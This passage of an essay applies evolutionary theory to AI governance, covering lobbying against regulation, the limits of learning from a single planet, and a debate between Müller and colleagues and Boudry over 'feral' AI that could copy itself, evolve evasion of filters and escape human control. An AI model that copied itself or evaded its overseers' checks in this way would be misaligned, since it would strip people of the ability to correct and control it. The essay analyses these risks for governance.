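One objection to Frank's model is that policing could take billions of generations to evolve, as Brandvain and Wade found. This objection doesn't apply to companies, which have foresight and could agree on a policing scheme much faster. But foresight also helps cheats prepare for inspections, so a defence's success against mutant cells is poor evidence that it would work against a company.

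The lesson about shared fate applies less strongly to AI developers because they can leave an industry body. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* distinguishes common interest "by necessity", where the parts cannot withdraw, as with mitochondria, from common interest "by contingency", where they can. Developers in an industry body have the second kind, so each will remain a member only while staying serves it better than leaving.

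Lobbying is a more serious problem. In Leigh's parliament of genes, the many genes that lose from cheating tend to defeat the few that gain, but in politics the few often have the advantage. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A developer might lose billions under a strict law, while a typical voter would gain a small reduction in a risk that is hard to see.

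AI companies are helping to decide how strong their regulator will be. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The governor vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, and he signed a less strict one a year later. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive AI regulation. Companies can also push for safeguards, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave $20 million to a group that supports them.

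### One planet

Policing in bees and fair meiosis exist today because groups that suppressed competition among their parts better left more descendants. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* that this kind of selection cannot produce good global institutions. Selection for good planetary management would need a population of planets, and "we have only one patch". They write about the environment, but the argument applies to any worldwide danger.

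Suppose 500 planets governed AI well and had a 1% chance of catastrophe per decade, while another 500 governed it badly and had a 10% chance. After a century, about 452 well-governed planets and 174 badly governed ones would survive, so the well-governed share would rise from 50% to 72% among the survivors. A single badly governed planet would have a 65% chance of destruction over that century and nothing to learn from.

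Its inhabitants could not learn much from survival either. If they started out 50% confident that their planet was well governed, a decade without catastrophe should raise that only to 52%. An AI regulator's clean record would be similarly weak evidence that it could prevent a rare disaster.

Selection among nations is a poor substitute. Waring and colleagues estimate that there are about 200 nations, which last roughly 250 years each, and about 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. At those rates, the world replaces less than one nation a year and at least 15 million companies. Companies can therefore adapt much faster than the governments that regulate them. Nations also compete with one another, which tends to reward whatever makes a nation strong, even if it endangers other nations.

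### Whether foresight can replace selection

People arguably do not need selection among a thousand planets, because they can predict a disaster, copy rules that work elsewhere and design institutions on purpose. Waring and colleagues concede that models of cultural evolution leave out foresight, and that solving global problems takes far less cooperation than a full evolutionary transition.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that saved the ozone layer, supports this reply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the treaty two years later. But the governments had a visible warning before the worst harm, a few large manufacturers to regulate, and substitutes that the manufacturers could sell. AI also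 has few leading developers, but a catastrophe might come without a visible warning, and no substitute for a frontier model offers the same profits and military advantages.

Governments can copy each other's successes only if they can see which rules work. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days before California's law took effect, and the state then amended the act to resemble California's more closely. Uniform rules are easier for companies to follow, but New York could not have known whether California's rules worked. Governments may also copy lax rules that attract investment. After a global catastrophe, no jurisdiction would have the chance to copy a more successful neighbour.

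Deliberate design has a good record where failures are frequent and each does limited damage. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer despite fierce competition, because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe airlines. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and even its makers do not fully understand it. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, whereas a nuclear engineer can list the ways a reactor might lose its coolant.

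So foresight can replace selection for some parts of a regulator. An agency can hide faults in practice models and count how many its inspectors find, or assign auditors in different ways and compare the results. It cannot use such tests to find out whether the whole system would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Domesticated or feral AI

A separate debate concerns the evolution of AI systems rather than companies. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of AI whose components and learning rules could undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, where systems copy themselves and compete without human control. In ecosystem settings, even very simple programs reliably evolve cheating and parasitism. Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving toward such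 settings and could lead to a new major transition.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that the danger from evolving AI does not depend on superhuman intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The article also considers breeding AI risky. Farmers selected cows for milk, which did not make them better at escaping. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might make it better at escaping. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The article therefore calls for people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

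The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that AI is domesticated, building on his earlier work with Simon Friederich. They had disagreed with Hendrycks, arguing that competition need not produce selfish AI if people do the selecting. Dog breeders selected for obedience, and AI companies mostly select for helpfulness. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI to kill, but its traits reflect what its breeders wanted. They agree that AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave threat.

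Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, applies this to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites AI coding agents and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry notes that people chose the tests that decide which agents survive. He also argues that selection by many separate parties, such as hobbyists and rival firms, is not blind, just as it was not blind when thousands of farmers bred crops without a central plan. He is right that people do the selecting, but many breeders who each want a system that evades some filter could still produce a very evasive one.

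Boudry's comparison with chess programs is weaker. Chess programs became far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control, but they can only move pieces. An AI agent that writes software and uses the internet gains more ways to escape control as it improves, whether or not it has any drive to do so.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues object that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it, yet the system would fail about 1,000 times in a billion tasks. They also cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and regard such copying as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution rather than a product of it. They argue that governments should plan for the worst outcome experts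 consider possible, because the stakes include the collapse of society.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that such precaution ignores what society loses by forgoing a technology. He cites countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused more clots than the vaccine did. The criticism is fair against a rule that considers only the worst case, which could justify stopping almost any training run. It is much less persuasive against narrow measures, and Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

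He expects that even feral AI would lead to an arms race rather than the end of the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. However, Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a fungal disease had contributed to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species.

The evidence both sides cite better supports Boudry's view of present AI systems, whose developers still decide which ones to train and release. The self-replication results show that this control could fail. Rana and Singh propose making the boundary easier to regulate by checking whether a system can copy itself, pass on changes, vary, face selection and reach outside resources.

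If Boudry is right, the traits of AI depend largely on what its developers are rewarded for, which strengthens the case for regulating them. If AI became feral, fining or licensing its original developer would no longer control it, so these measures would have to work before that happened.

### People and AI as one unit

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest a different evolving unit, a combination of people and AI that might grow so dependent on each other that selection acted on them together. Rainey develops the idea in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which describes three routes. First, AI that does not reproduce could change which people succeed. Second, AI that does reproduce could form a partnership with people, as two microbes once did. Third, parents could pass AI systems on to their children, so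 that the pair had descendants. Only the last two would create a combined unit that reproduced.

Selection on such a unit might not leave people in charge. Rainey thinks they could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but controlled by its nucleus. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* stresses that he is describing the conditions for a transition rather than predicting one. Those conditions are far from being met, since a child who inherits a parent's phone can replace it the next day.

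Rainey's remarks on businesses matter more for AI governance. Businesses do not usually reproduce, but a company that stored its routines, training and decisions in an AI system could copy that system into a new company and recruit people to work with it. A franchise already does part of this with a manual. If the copies founded more companies like themselves, businesses would become much more Darwinian, and control over copying would matter for companies as it does for cells.

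### Which lessons survive

| Difference | Lesson it weakens | Lesson that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are few | Selection will predictably favour careless companies | Small groups find policing easier |
| They seldom reproduce | Bottlenecks and germlines are close models for companies | Careless growth can harm the group |
| They copy one another and exchange staff | Unrelated members always race | Profitable cheating spreads unless rules remove the profit |
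| They plan ahead | Policing must develop slowly, and defences that stop mutant cells will stop companies | Cheating must be likely to cost more than it gains |
| They can leave | Membership creates a shared fate | Members stay while leaving would cost them more |
| They lobby and rewrite the rules | The many will defeat the few | Enforcers must be independent of those they police |
| There is only one planet | Institutions that have lasted must be good at preventing catastrophe | People can test parts of a regulator where failures are frequent and limited |
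| AI systems, alone or combined with people, might become the evolving units | Regulating companies is enough | Control over reproduction limits what selection can do |
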